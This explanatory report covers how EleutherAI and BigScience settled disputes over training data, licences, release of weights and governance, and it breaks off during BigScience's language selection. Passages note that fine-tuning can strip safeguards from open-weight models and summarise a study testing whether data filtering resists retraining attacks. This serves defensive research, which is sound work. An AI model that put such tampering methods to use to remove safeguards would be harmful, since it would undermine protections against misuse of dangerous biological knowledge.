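# How Community-Run AI Model Projects Decided Disputes over Data, Licences, Refusals and Release

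## What these projects are and what they have to decide

A community-run model project is an effort to build an AI model, or the data for training one, in which volunteers or a nonprofit do much of the work and have some say in the result. Many make language models, the programs behind chatbots. Some make only datasets, such as large collections of captioned images. EleutherAI, one of the earliest projects, began in July 2020 as an attempt to make a public equivalent of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had built and kept on its own machines. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) describes the early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields.

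With most language models that anyone can download, a company or institute finishes and publishes the model before outsiders adapt it. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects and found that only a few grassroots efforts had let outsiders take part from the start.

Anyone who builds an AI model has to decide what data to train it on, how to license it, which requests it should refuse, and whether to release it. In a company, managers can settle disputes over these questions by telling staff what to do. Projects run by volunteers need another way to settle them, because volunteers don't have to follow orders and can leave, or copy the work and continue it on their own.

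### From raw text to a finished model

A language model is a large network of calculating units. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the other. During training, the model makes predictions about text, and a procedure adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. The model's abilities are stored in the weights through this training, not written in by hand. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of a model into stages, and each kind of dispute usually arises at a particular stage.

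Developers start by collecting text, much of it from the web. They then remove harmful content, duplicates, private information, copyrighted works and sometimes passages that contain dangerous knowledge, a process called dataset filtering. People who agree on these aims can still disagree about what to remove. For example, a word list meant to catch pornography can also throw out medical advice. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) warn in *BigScience* that automatic filters introduce biases of their own, which developers often fail to examine. Ownership is also a problem, since most of the text was written by people who never gave permission for its use. A project can adopt an opt-out rule, using material unless the owner asks for its removal, or an opt-in rule, using it only after the owner consents.

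The next stage is pre-training, in which the model learns from the dataset and becomes a base model. At the largest companies, this takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. Volunteers seldom own such machines. BigScience, a research workshop that trained a multilingual model named BLOOM, borrowed time on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer with close to 2,700 of these chips. Many choices at this stage, such as the number of layers in the network, are technical, and the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) classes them as poorly suited to community control. It classes the choice of a model's values as well suited, because that choice is normative and calls for input from many kinds of people. The survey notes that the boundary is blurry, since decisions made while designing the model also affect its behaviour and biases.

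A base model only continues text. To make it answer questions, developers fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller dataset, often of example answers that people have written or ranked. Most disputes about refusals arise at this stage. If the examples include a request for a bomb recipe followed by a polite refusal, the model learns to decline similar requests, and removing those examples makes it comply more often. Volunteers therefore argue over the contributor guidelines, which tell them how to write, label and rank answers.

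Choices about data tend to outlast choices about refusals. One group's fine-tuning can reverse another's, and according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, a team that includes members of EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, filtered the training data instead, and report in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that the resulting safeguards resist later tampering. They cite Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model already has, so a little more training can bring those abilities back. A model that was not trained on the material has less ability to recover. If this is right, the people who choose the data have a more lasting influence on a published model than the people who write its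 refusals.

### Licences

A licence sets out what others may do with weights, data or code. Projects have to consider licences both when they release their work and when they choose training text, which has licences of its own. Linåker and colleagues interviewed developers who had filtered their data, and in some cases issued their work under two licences, to stay within copyright law.

A permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, allows almost any reuse, usually if people keep the notices of authorship. A copyleft licence also allows reuse, but anyone who distributes a changed version must do so under the same licence. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that approves licences as open source, gives the GNU General Public License as an example. The BSD licence has no such condition, so code under it may go into a proprietary product. Copyleft applies only to works derived from the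 original, so distributing a copyleft program alongside another one doesn't change the other's licence.

The Open Source Initiative's *Permissive and Copyleft Are Not Antonyms* objects to using "permissive" as the opposite of copyleft. In the Initiative's view, all open source licences are permissive, and the contrast makes copyleft look like a restriction. It recommends speaking of reciprocity instead, though the older usage has persisted.

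Neither kind of licence may forbid use for a particular purpose. The Open Source Initiative says an author cannot stop "evil people" from using an open source program. A Responsible AI License, or RAIL, breaks with that rule by allowing free use and sharing of a model except for a list of forbidden uses. BigScience wrote one for BLOOM. Disputes over RAILs are about whether the makers of a model should try to govern what strangers do with it. A licence can do this only through the law. It gives the licensor grounds for a complaint or a lawsuit, but no technical means to block the use itself.

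### Why nobody can recall released weights

The release decision is whether, when and to whom to give a model's weights or a dataset. A developer who keeps a model on its own servers can monitor its use, block some users, repair the safeguards and shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which argues against releasing the weights of the most capable systems, lists these controls and points out that the developer loses all of them over any downloaded copy. Whoever downloads the model can retrain it, remove its safeguards and pass it on without the developer knowing. Taking down the original download page does not affect copies already made. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* gives the example of gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published in 2025. People were downloading it more than three million times a month in 2026, and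 OpenAI had no way to reverse the release.

Supporters of release want developers to lose some control over released models, because a developer cannot take away a copy it cannot reach. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* grants that open weights also let people run a model privately, adapt it to neglected languages, audit it, and depend less on a few providers.

A project cannot undo the release of a model, so a narrow majority in favour binds everyone for good. A narrow majority against binds them only until the question comes up again, because a project that holds a model back can still release it later.

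### Ways of deciding

Many volunteers came from open source software and brought its habits with them. Karl Fogel's handbook *Producing Open Source Software*, in its section *Consensus-based Democracy*, describes how such projects usually decide by consensus and vote when they can't reach it. Consensus means an agreement that everyone is willing to live with, and a group has reached it when someone proposes that it has and nobody disagrees. Silence can count as consent because a software project keeps every earlier version of its code and can restore one, so an objector who turns up late has usually lost little. Fogel makes an exception for acts that nobody can revoke, such as a press release. Nobody can revoke a release of weights either, so informal consensus is a much riskier basis for it than for a change to code.

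EleutherAI has the loosest arrangement among the model projects. It holds open discussions on a chat server that anyone may join, and people are members if they consider themselves members. BigScience relied on consensus in about thirty working groups. Under its rules, a decision could go ahead only after the group had dealt with the concerns of the people it affected and of those who knew the subject. BigCode, which builds models that write program code, has a steering committee that may decide as a last resort when the wider group cannot agree.

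Aggregated ratings settle a matter without debate. Many people each judge a few examples, and the project combines their judgements. SpeakLeash, a Polish foundation, collected more than 60,000 responses to surveys about toxic text in this way. The raters see single examples and may never see the rule that results from their ratings. In a binding ballot, people vote on the rule itself. Debian, an operating system made by volunteers, does this for contested policy questions. Fogel advises projects to vote rarely, because a vote ends the discussion in which someone might have found a better answer. A vote also forces a project to decide who can vote, and so to rank some contributors above others. Fogel distinguishes votes from polls, in which the developers ask a wider circle of users for their opinion and then decide whether to treat the result as binding.

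Some decisions fall to whoever controls the computers or would be legally responsible for the result. At BigScience, only the company Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators, and Linåker and colleagues report that the company's chief scientific officer had the final say.

Anyone who still disagrees can fork the project, which means copying its work and changing it without asking. Software forks are rare, according to the chapter *Social and Political Infrastructure* in *Producing Open Source Software*, but a split usually hurts everybody, so leaders compromise to avoid one. The threat of a fork probably gives model projects less reason to compromise, because a separate version is easier to make. A software fork needs people to maintain it for years, while someone who wants a chatbot that refuses less needs a dataset and some computing time. A developer at Meta told Linåker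 and colleagues of about 60,000 altered and re-uploaded versions of the company's Llama models, which the developer would "call forks".

Projects combine these methods. For example, EleutherAI's core team makes the final decisions on two software libraries that many outsiders depend on, but lets volunteers run other work themselves.

### Speaking, deciding and carrying out

Accounts of public participation often conflate who may speak, who decides and who can carry out the decision. A chat server open to anyone settles only who may speak. Scholars of government separated speaking from deciding long ago. *The urban right to AI* (2026) cites Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder, which ranks forms of participation by how much power they hand over, regardless of how many people take part, and places consultation without decision power well below partnership. Archon Fung's later scheme, which Mushkani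 (2026) takes up in *Voices in the Loop*, classifies participation by who takes part, how they deliberate and what authority they have.

This report treats carrying out a decision separately from making it, because a volunteer project has no administration to put its decisions into effect. Its members may agree to train on a cleaner dataset but lack the computers to do it. After a release, people who never had a vote can make the change that the project rejected.

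Mushkani catalogued 131 AI projects with some documented means for affected people to influence decisions. This participation was documented most often in framing the problem (85 projects) and governance (72), less often in data collection (37), and seldom in model training (16) or model development (9). Mushkani cautions that the catalogue is incomplete, since it covers only projects that left public documents and the searches ran mainly in English and German.

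### What evidence survives

Much of the evidence about these disputes comes from people who ran the projects. Organisers of BigScience wrote its main retrospective, and members of EleutherAI wrote theirs. Both groups are frank about much that went badly, but a volunteer who lost an argument and left would have told the story differently. Surveys provide little evidence of what such volunteers thought. More than 1,200 people registered for BigScience, Akiki and colleagues could trace contributions by 365 of them, and 24 answered the closing survey. None of the 24 said they would refuse to join a follow-up project, but this is weak evidence that volunteers were satisfied, because the unhappy ones were presumably the least likely to reply.

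Chat records are also patchy. EleutherAI holds most of its discussions in public, where anyone can search them. BigScience used an invitation-only workspace, and LAION, a group that makes image datasets, had a second, private server for much of its research, as Phang and colleagues note. The surviving records often show a decision without the argument that led to it.

The interviews by Linåker and colleagues are the broadest outside study, but they too have gaps. The researchers first picked models by download counts, found no community-driven project among them, and added several they already knew. They spoke to developers, who were recalling past events, but not to ordinary contributors or users. Safety hardly came up, so the study is little help on refusals.

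Failed projects are the hardest to trace. A developer at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, told the same researchers that many open source AI projects appear for a month or two and then vanish. Mushkani found an end date for only 29 of the 131 projects in the catalogue. This report covers EleutherAI, BigScience, Debian and the rest because they left behind charters, guidelines, ballots, forum threads or retrospectives. That favours projects that lasted and had someone with the time to write things down. The cases are therefore not a representative sample, and they can't be used to estimate how often disputes end in one way or another.

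## EleutherAI: releases and training data settled by open discussion

EleutherAI released all its best-known early models before it existed as a legal organisation. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded it in July 2020 as a server on Discord, a chat service. Leahy told VentureBeat in early 2021 that it had started as something of a joke, when he suggested on another server that somebody should build a copy of GPT-3.

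The server has channels for general discussion and channels for particular projects. Anyone who joins can immediately read all of them except a few private ones for administration and moderation. Neither BigScience nor LAION was as open. According to Phang and colleagues, a member starts a project by running some first experiments alone, recruits volunteers if others are interested, and then asks for time on the group's shared computers and perhaps for a new channel. Nobody has to approve the idea, but somebody has to grant the computing time, and Phang and colleagues don't explain who that is or how they choose. This is an important gap for a group that trains large models, because a project can't get beyond discussion without computing time.

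The server was first called LibreAI, and the founders asked members to suggest a better name and vote on it. In a retrospective on its first year, EleutherAI (2021) reprinted Leahy's message announcing the result. He wrote that there had been good suggestions but "not too much voting", so "we've decided" on EleutherAI, after the Greek word for liberty. In Karl Fogel's terms this was a poll, since the founders asked for opinions but made the choice themselves.

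Nobody seems to have decided when to publish the first models. Early in the project, members trained two versions of GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, on chips that Google lent to researchers. They thought of these as practice for something much larger and, by their own account, forgot about them. The models sat in storage for months until Black announced their release on 21 March 2021. Members had expected little interest in such small models and were surprised when people downloaded them more than 100,000 times. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, followed in June. Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki led the work on it, using chips that would otherwise have stood idle.

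EleutherAI was more firmly committed to releasing its largest model. In January 2021 the cloud company CoreWeave agreed to supply the hardware for a model on the scale of GPT-3. No money changed hands, but in return EleutherAI would thank the company prominently, make a smaller version that was easier to run, and publish the weights for anyone to use. Stella Biderman, who announced the deal on the group's server, noted that the group had already planned to publish them. Still, the agreement made release a condition of getting the hardware a year before the model existed, so anyone who later had doubts would have had to argue against an existing commitment.

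A shortage of chips delayed the work until late 2021. EleutherAI recalls in its second retrospective that members finished their checks and started the training run "without any dissenting responses at the time". Members took silence as agreement, which was fairly safe because they could have stopped the run. They left its progress public without announcing it, to see who was watching, and the first person to notice was apparently an anonymous user of the message board 4chan. When training ended, the group told everyone on the server that the weights would follow in a week, on 9 February 2022. It usually avoided promising dates but set this one to motivate itself. Members spent the week rushing to test the model and write the paper.

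### The case for release

In 2019 Leahy had trained a copy of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, but he withheld it after safety researchers persuaded him that publishing it would set a bad precedent. By mid-2021 EleutherAI had explained its reasons for publishing in an essay, *Why Release a Large Language Model?* It gives three arguments that the benefits of release outweigh the risks.

One argument is that safety researchers need the weights. Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model's internal calculations produce its answers, and they can't do much of this by sending questions to a company's server. Some abilities worth studying, such as picking up a task from a few examples, show up clearly only in large models. EleutherAI also thought the first AI system able to transform society might be little more than a larger version of existing ones, in which case findings about current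 models might apply to it. Finally, GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, so the group concluded that models of that size were not a danger to the world and that researchers had time to study them before more dangerous ones arrived.

The claim about research has held up well. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022), the paper that accompanied the largest model, lists seven works on the limits and ethics of language models that earlier public releases had made possible. But EleutherAI overestimated some of the demand. It offered partly trained versions of GPT-NeoX-20B to anyone who asked, and by the second retrospective it had received no serious requests. Pythia, a later suite of models designed for studying how training works, did better, with two papers citing it within a week of its release in December 2022.

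The weaker step in the argument is from "researchers need the weights" to "everyone should have them", because a project could give weights only to applicants it had vetted. EleutherAI would presumably reply that vetting favours people with credentials, which many of its own early members lacked. GPT-3's quiet first year was also poor evidence about what people would do with copies that nobody monitors, because OpenAI kept that model on its own servers.

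In the essay, EleutherAI claimed that more than 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper describing it. The paper showed that a fairly simple design gains striking new abilities when made much bigger. Well-funded groups could then build their own, and EleutherAI named six comparable models from companies and institutes in the United States, China and South Korea. It also argued that the most dangerous 1 per cent of actors would likely cause more than 99 per cent of the harm, and that since nobody could keep the technology from them, withholding it would mainly handicap everyone else.

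Neither percentage comes with a calculation. The list of rivals is decent evidence that nobody could stop large companies and governments from building such models, although two of the six, Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG, came out before GPT-3 and so could not have been influenced by its paper. But EleutherAI also argued that if volunteers could build such a model in their free time, almost anyone could. Its own experience is evidence against this. The volunteers relied on donated hardware, lost months to the chip shortage, and ended with a model of 20 billion parameters after aiming for about as many as GPT-3's 175 billion. Even that took 96 data-centre chips and 1,830 hours of training. Running the finished model took two high-end gaming cards, according to Black and colleagues. A harasser or small-time fraudster could never have trained GPT-NeoX-20B, but could well afford to use it. The argument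 therefore depends heavily on assuming that such people do little harm in total, and the essay offers no evidence for this.

EleutherAI also called withholding models "security through obscurity", which means protecting a system by keeping its workings secret. Security engineers distrust this practice. The essay treats language models as only the latest tool for spreading falsehoods, and regards cheap troll farms and social media algorithms as more serious threats. On this view, a company that keeps its model behind a paid service gets credit for safety while giving up almost nothing. Society responded to doctored photographs without banning Photoshop, and EleutherAI thought it should respond to machine-written text in the same way, by studying the attacks and developing defences.

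The comparison with computer security only partly works. Engineers publish a flaw in a program so that its owner can fix it. Publishing a language model may help people study machine-written propaganda, but there is no equivalent fix for readers who believe it. Delaying release also has some value, because it could give people time to build defences. EleutherAI itself cited an OpenAI estimate that rivals would need about six months to catch up. The comparison with troll farms depended on the models and prices of 2021, and it gets weaker as models improve.

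### The limit, and Leahy's change of course

The essay's one limit is that EleutherAI would not release an unprecedentedly large model, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because no one could know what it was capable of. A quadrillion parameters is more than 5,000 times the size of GPT-3, and the essay gives no threshold between the two. The limit fits the rest of the argument, because a group can plausibly say that the damage is done only if others already have a stronger model than the one it publishes.

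Black and colleagues made this condition explicit. They expected GPT-NeoX-20B to add little to the race for more capable systems, because the leading organisations already had stronger models and the most important discovery, that scaling works, was already public. They expected the release to benefit mostly people with less money. They warned that the argument "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release" and told others to think carefully about what they published and when. They were harsher about critics who wanted to keep large models for companies and governments, which they thought far more likely than a random individual to do large-scale harm. That is a fair complaint about who holds power, but it doesn't show that giving individuals the model too would be harmless.

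The paper is a weaker record of a decision because EleutherAI had publicly promised to release the weights before its members wrote most of it. The main reasons had been on EleutherAI's blog since 2021, so they were not invented afterwards as an excuse. But a reader of the draft who found a serious problem would have had to persuade the group to break a public promise and its agreement with CoreWeave.

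Critics' two main objections were that open models might speed up the arrival of dangerously capable AI and that they might put it in the wrong hands. Nora Belrose, an interpretability researcher at EleutherAI who rejects both, summarised them in the second retrospective. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021), the group's paper on its training dataset, had already conceded part of the first objection by accepting that the dataset could speed up AI development. It replied that halting technology is close to impossible and that people can solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, only by building and testing systems. Later events partly supported both sides. Companies trained on the Pile, and EleutherAI's volunteers learned skills that companies paid highly for. Wang and Gao both went to OpenAI, Gao to work on alignment. Many machine learning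 enthusiasts who might not otherwise have taken up safety research also came to it through the server.

Leahy's position shifted in 2022, when he and Black started Conjecture, an alignment research company that does not publish its models by default, though it may make exceptions. Conjecture still defended the release of EleutherAI's models and pointed out that EleutherAI had never had a policy of publishing everything. At Conjecture, somebody must argue for publishing a result, whereas on an open server the result is often public before anyone has considered whether to publish it. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, writing that EleutherAI considered the release of major models seriously but could not examine every conversation in the same way, and relied on its members' sense of responsibility.

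EleutherAI soon stopped trying to build the largest open model. GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest freely available language model when it came out, but by the end of 2022 it was in a three-way tie for sixth. Researchers no longer needed the group for access to large models, so its members turned to studying models, which they say had always been the aim.

### What went into the Pile

OpenAI had not released the text it used to train GPT-3, so EleutherAI had to assemble its own. VentureBeat reported that a team of ten selected it. EleutherAI released the resulting dataset, the Pile, at the end of 2020. It holds 825 gibibytes of mostly English text from 22 sources, including medical papers, court opinions, patents, computer code and film subtitles.

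Gao and colleagues describe three sources that they considered and dropped for reasons other than size or language:

| Source | Why they left it out |
|---|---|
| US Congressional Record, from 1800 | It contained a large quantity of extremely racist speech. |
| Fan fiction | Other material was easier to obtain. |
| Literotica, a site for erotic stories | It contained racial stereotypes, needed more checking than the team had given other sources, and would have been the only short fiction in the dataset. |

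The team had already downloaded and processed Literotica when it gave up on fan fiction for practical reasons. Erotica would then have been the model's only example of short stories, which counted against including it. Erotica was therefore left out partly because fan fiction was inconvenient to collect, though someone who saw only the finished dataset might assume the reason was a moral rule.

The exclusions are also in some tension with the paper's general position. Gao and colleagues preferred to "document" troubling material rather than "eliminate" it, because material unsuitable for one use of a general-purpose dataset may be fine for another. They called it unproductive to tackle offensive output by cleaning the training data. They argued that a person can read a racist text without becoming racist, and that a good model should learn to do the same. They admitted that no model could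 yet do this reliably, so they made some exclusions. Leahy similarly told VentureBeat that a model should learn all it can about evil in order to fight it.

The team used a stricter test of permission than was usual at the time. It checked whether each source's text was public, whether the use complied with the host site's terms, and whether the authors had consented, and it treated doubtful consent as no consent. Only about half of the 22 sources passed the consent test. Five failed on both terms and consent, including Books3, the film subtitles, and YouTube subtitles that EleutherAI had collected itself. The team published these results and kept all five sources.

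Books3 was the most contentious source. It held about 100 gibibytes of books copied from Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site, and was the third-largest source in the training mix, at 12 per cent. Gao and colleagues wanted it because whole books teach a model to keep track of a long text and tell a coherent story. Their definition of public data excluded anything available only through a torrent or the dark web, but they classed Books3 as public because Shawn Presser, one of the paper's twelve authors, had already reposted it online.

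Gao and colleagues defended including the five sources much as others had defended releasing models. They argued that people had already spread these datasets widely, so including them did not add significantly to the harm. This is less convincing for books than for GPT-3. Writers had an interest in how many people copied and used their books, and the Pile offered their work, cleaned and ready for training, to every developer who wanted it. Gao and colleagues also argued that US law allowed the use because it was non-commercial and transformed the books for a different purpose. At best, that argument covered EleutherAI but not every company that downloaded the file. Black and colleagues mention one commercial model, Jurassic-1, whose makers confirmed privately that they had trained it on the Pile.

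The people who wrote the books had no part in these discussions. Anyone who knew about the open chat server could object there, but a novelist had no reason to be on it. Legal objections came later. In August 2023 Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, complained to The Eye, the online archive that hosted Books3, and The Eye removed it. Copies that people had already downloaded remained, as did the models trained on them.

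### Starting again with openly licensed text

Unlike the Pile, EleutherAI's next large dataset, the Common Pile, was limited to text in the public domain or under an open licence. EleutherAI members worked with researchers from the University of Toronto, Hugging Face, the Allen Institute for AI and elsewhere to collect the text in late 2024. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) mention takedown notices against the Pile as one reason unlicensed text makes datasets hard to share. The Common Pile contains about eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, roughly nine times as much as the Pile.

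The team defined an open licence as one that lets anyone use, change and share a work for any purpose. This includes Creative Commons licences that require attribution or sharing on the same terms, and excludes those that forbid commercial use or adaptation. It was harder to tell whether a licence was genuine, because people often repost someone else's work under an open licence they had no right to grant, which the team calls licence laundering. The team therefore rejected collections with unreliable licence labels. For speech, it chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand and transcribed 1.1 million videos that their makers had openly licensed. For web pages, it searched for Creative Commons notices and then checked the 1,000 largest sites itself, because a notice may cover only a single photograph on a page. Most of the books were published before 1929, so their US copyright has expired.

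Kandpal and colleagues don't claim that every author agreed to AI training. Someone who put an open licence on an essay in 2010 probably never thought about it, but they did permit reuse for any purpose, which is much closer to an opt-in rule than anything in the Pile.

To find out how much the restriction hurt performance, the team trained identical small models on different datasets. The model trained on the team's selection from the Common Pile beat the one trained on the old Pile on all but two tests. The model trained on FineWeb, a large unlicensed collection of web pages, did best on most tests. The team then trained two models of 7 billion parameters, named Comma. The first, trained on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), beat models of the same size and training budget that used unlicensed data on more than half of the tests. It was strong on academic knowledge and code but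 weak on everyday common sense. The second, trained on two trillion tokens, was competitive with Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model.

These results show that a developer could match the open models of two years earlier without unlicensed text, but not that this would work at the frontier. Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model from 2025, did better on most tests after training on 36 trillion tokens, far more than the Common Pile contains. For its two-trillion-token model, the team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. The weakness in common sense may also be hard to remove, since the dataset contains few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sports, which people seldom release under an open licence.

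### Filtering out dangerous biology

The Common Pile team also filtered its text for toxic language before training, which departed from the preference for documenting data rather than removing it. In *Deep Ignorance*, published two months later, O'Brien and colleagues went much further and tested whether a model trained without text about dangerous biology can be kept from learning it later.

The team began with 24,453 documents related to biological threats and had another language model extract a list of telling terms from them. They flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms, which was about 8 per cent of the documents. In the strict version of the filter, the team discarded all the flagged documents. In a more lenient version, for the final stage of training, they used a small classifier to restore the harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1 per cent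 of the computing power needed for training. The team then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered text and tested them with questions about weapons-related biology that experts had written to be harmless in themselves.

On the harder form of the test, in which a model could not compare the answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge was not noticeably worse. The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 300 million tokens of the relevant biology over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose safeguards were added after training. Ordinary retraining on Wikipedia articles quickly undid those added safeguards but left the filtered models unchanged.

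O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge limits to this protection. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and anyone able to do that could continue for longer. They think the main obstacle would be obtaining good text on the subject, since the documents and questions they used had cost another team more than $200,000 to make. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that a user includes in a prompt or that it finds with a search tool. A further safeguard helped against this, but no defence they tried stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied that information.

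O'Brien and colleagues never mention the 2021 paper, but their study revises half of its argument about filtering. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke. To explain why their own filtering succeeded, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise knowledge, which a model gets from a small number of documents, and fails on tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with crimes. If they are right, Gao and colleagues had a point about racism, their example, and were wrong only to make it a general rule. Biderman worked on both papers and proposed the idea for the later one.

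The team published its models but withheld the text it had removed, as a precaution. The original dataset and the filter's code are both public, so a determined person could presumably rebuild much of that text, and in 2021 EleutherAI might have called withholding it security through obscurity. The team adopted the boundary of dangerous knowledge implied by an existing set of test questions instead of defining its own, and acknowledged that drawing such lines for real use is difficult. If filters of this kind become normal, whoever writes the test questions will have considerable influence over what open models are trained on.

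### From server to institute

By the time of these studies, EleutherAI had become a different kind of organisation. After GPT-NeoX-20B came out, the group nearly stopped working. Leaders left for other jobs, the remaining members went where there was more activity, and people on the server wondered whether the group was finished. Leahy had concluded that volunteers won't do boring work without pay. Biderman reached a similar view, turned down a move to industry, and spent the summer of 2022 planning a nonprofit. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, supported the group while it reorganised.

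EleutherAI incorporated in early 2023. Leahy and Black stepped down, and EleutherAI announced that Biderman, Curtis Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit would run the institute, funded by donations and grants. A board of directors would advise them. Its members included Colin Raffel, a researcher who later helped lead the Common Pile, and Leahy, whose own company had by then made secrecy its default. EleutherAI promised to keep the server open and the research public. The announcement did not describe a vote by EleutherAI's members on the new structure or its leaders.

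EleutherAI now has 15 full-time and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers. It still does most of its work on the public server, where it makes little distinction between employees and volunteers. In 2022 Phang and colleagues were proud that people with almost no background in computing had become core contributors within weeks, but today EleutherAI asks people who come to learn about AI research to "primarily observe". As of December 2026, its description of itself names the three founders but not the current directors, so newcomers can watch the research without knowing who would approve a model's release.

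## BigScience: a charter, language groups and a restrictive licence for BLOOM

Unlike EleutherAI, BigScience had a written structure from its first months. In late 2020 and early 2021, Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online, talked with GENCI, the public body that built the Jean Zay supercomputer, and IDRIS, the public body that runs it. They decided to train a language model about the size of GPT-3 in the open, with outside researchers involved from the start. The BigScience workshop opened in May 2021 and ran for about a year. Its 176-billion-parameter model, BLOOM, came out in July 2022.

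### Who could decide

On its organisation page, BigScience describes a steering committee with two halves. Every participant belonged to the scientific half, which had about 260 members at the time. They could comment on anything and propose new working groups, but their advice was not binding. The other half represented the supercomputer's stakeholders. A two-thirds majority of them could veto the organisers' decisions about how the project used the machine and what data passed through it.

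An organisation committee made the decisions. It consisted of working groups on subjects such as privacy, data sourcing and model design. The project started with ten groups and ended with thirty. Each had at least one chair, who kept the work moving and moderated discussion. Participants could ask to join any group if they had some time and some interest or expertise. A seat on the steering committee came with no power, so anyone who wanted influence had to join a group and do some of its work.

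The page sets a voting threshold only for the supercomputer's stakeholders, who could block a dataset but not choose one. Akiki and colleagues don't mention any use of this veto in their retrospective. It may still have mattered by discouraging organisers from proposing datasets the stakeholders would dislike.

In their daily work, however, the groups decided by consensus. This gave an individual more power than the organisation page did, because one person with a relevant objection could hold up a decision. Akiki and colleagues give no rule for judging which objections were relevant or when the group had dealt with them. That job presumably fell to the chairs, who held a joint call every two weeks and had to make sure other groups heard about decisions that concerned them. Most discussion took place in writing, on a chat service and in comments on shared documents, so that people in different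 time zones could follow it. The organisers still found live meetings better for subtle matters, but these were hard to arrange with participants on every continent.

According to Linåker and colleagues, Hugging Face's chief science officer had the final say. Wolf held that post and was also the workshop's general chair. The organisation page lists the general chair but does not give him the final say.

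### The ethical charter

The organisers wanted a statement of shared values that participants could refer to in later arguments. According to Akiki and colleagues, they first adopted value pluralism, under which people may rank values differently but may not dismiss each other's. They also separated intrinsic values, which were meant to last, from extrinsic ones, which served the intrinsic values and which the project could replace. For example, working across disciplines was an extrinsic value because it was a way of achieving inclusivity, which was intrinsic.

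Drafting alternated between live meetings every two weeks and periods of written comment. Arguments over how to define the values stirred up what Akiki and colleagues call "moral emotions", which the meetings helped to channel. The retrospective doesn't record which definitions people argued about or who gave way. Few people took part at first, but more joined once they had a draft to criticise. The organisers sent out a questionnaire to adopt the final version. They admit that it left less room to discuss individual points, but it reached people who had no time for ethical debates.

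*Stronger Together* (2023), a paper on how charters, licences and technical documentation fit together, credits the charter to "a thorough consensus process". That phrase describes the drafting better than the adoption, which used a questionnaire to collect separate answers. Akiki and colleagues don't report how many people replied or how much support the charter needed. In effect, a small group reached a consensus and asked everyone else to confirm it. This is a reasonable way to write a text with hundreds of people, but those who skipped the debate had little chance to change the result.

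The charter's main values are openness, reproducibility, responsibility, diversity and inclusivity. The charter does not rank them, which presumably made them easier to agree on but also meant that it could not settle conflicts between them. The later disputes over data and the licence were such conflicts. Openness was a reason to publish the training text and let anyone use the model, while responsibility was a reason to protect the people in the text and restrict some uses.

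The groups working on data wrote their own list of values. An early version, on a BigScience page about data governance, ranked "do no harm" first and made the other rights subject to it. *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Pai and colleagues, 2022), published near the end of the project, contains a later list without that rule. In this list, local expressions of values take precedence in local decisions.

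### Choosing languages and sources

BigScience trained BLOOM on ROOTS, a dataset of 1.6 terabytes in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) describe in *BLOOM* how BigScience chose the human languages. It started with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages and looked for fluent speakers to help. On the advice of language communities, it then expanded Swahili to the Niger-Congo languages, and Hindi and Urdu to the Indic languages. Finally, any group of three or more participants fluent in another language could add it if they promised to select the sources and guide the processing.

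Under this rule, people gained a say by taking on work. ROOTS includes Basque and Catalan but not German, Japanese or Russian, which have far more speakers. Jernite and colleagues explain that the project could cover only languages whose speakers committed enough time.

Speakers found many of the sources at events that BigScience ran with regional groups such as Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages. They catalogued 252 sources, and participants also proposed 456 websites to widen the geographical range. The material participants selected, together with program code, makes up 62 per cent of ROOTS.

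The other 38 per cent came from OSCAR, an existing collection of text from a crawl of the web. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for using it. Earlier models had relied heavily on web text, so leaving it out would have made BLOOM hard to compare with them. The project also had about a third less text than it needed to make the best use of its computing time. Laurençon and colleagues acknowledge that using OSCAR was hard to reconcile with the project's commitment to consent, because it is nearly impossible to identify everyone who wrote a crawled web page and ask their permission.

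Three volunteers could decide that BLOOM would include their language, but how well the model learned it depended largely on how much digital text existed in that language. English makes up 30 per cent of ROOTS, while all the Niger-Congo languages together come to about 0.4 gigabytes, less than 0.03 per cent. BLOOM translated well from Swahili into English but very poorly between Swahili and Yoruba.

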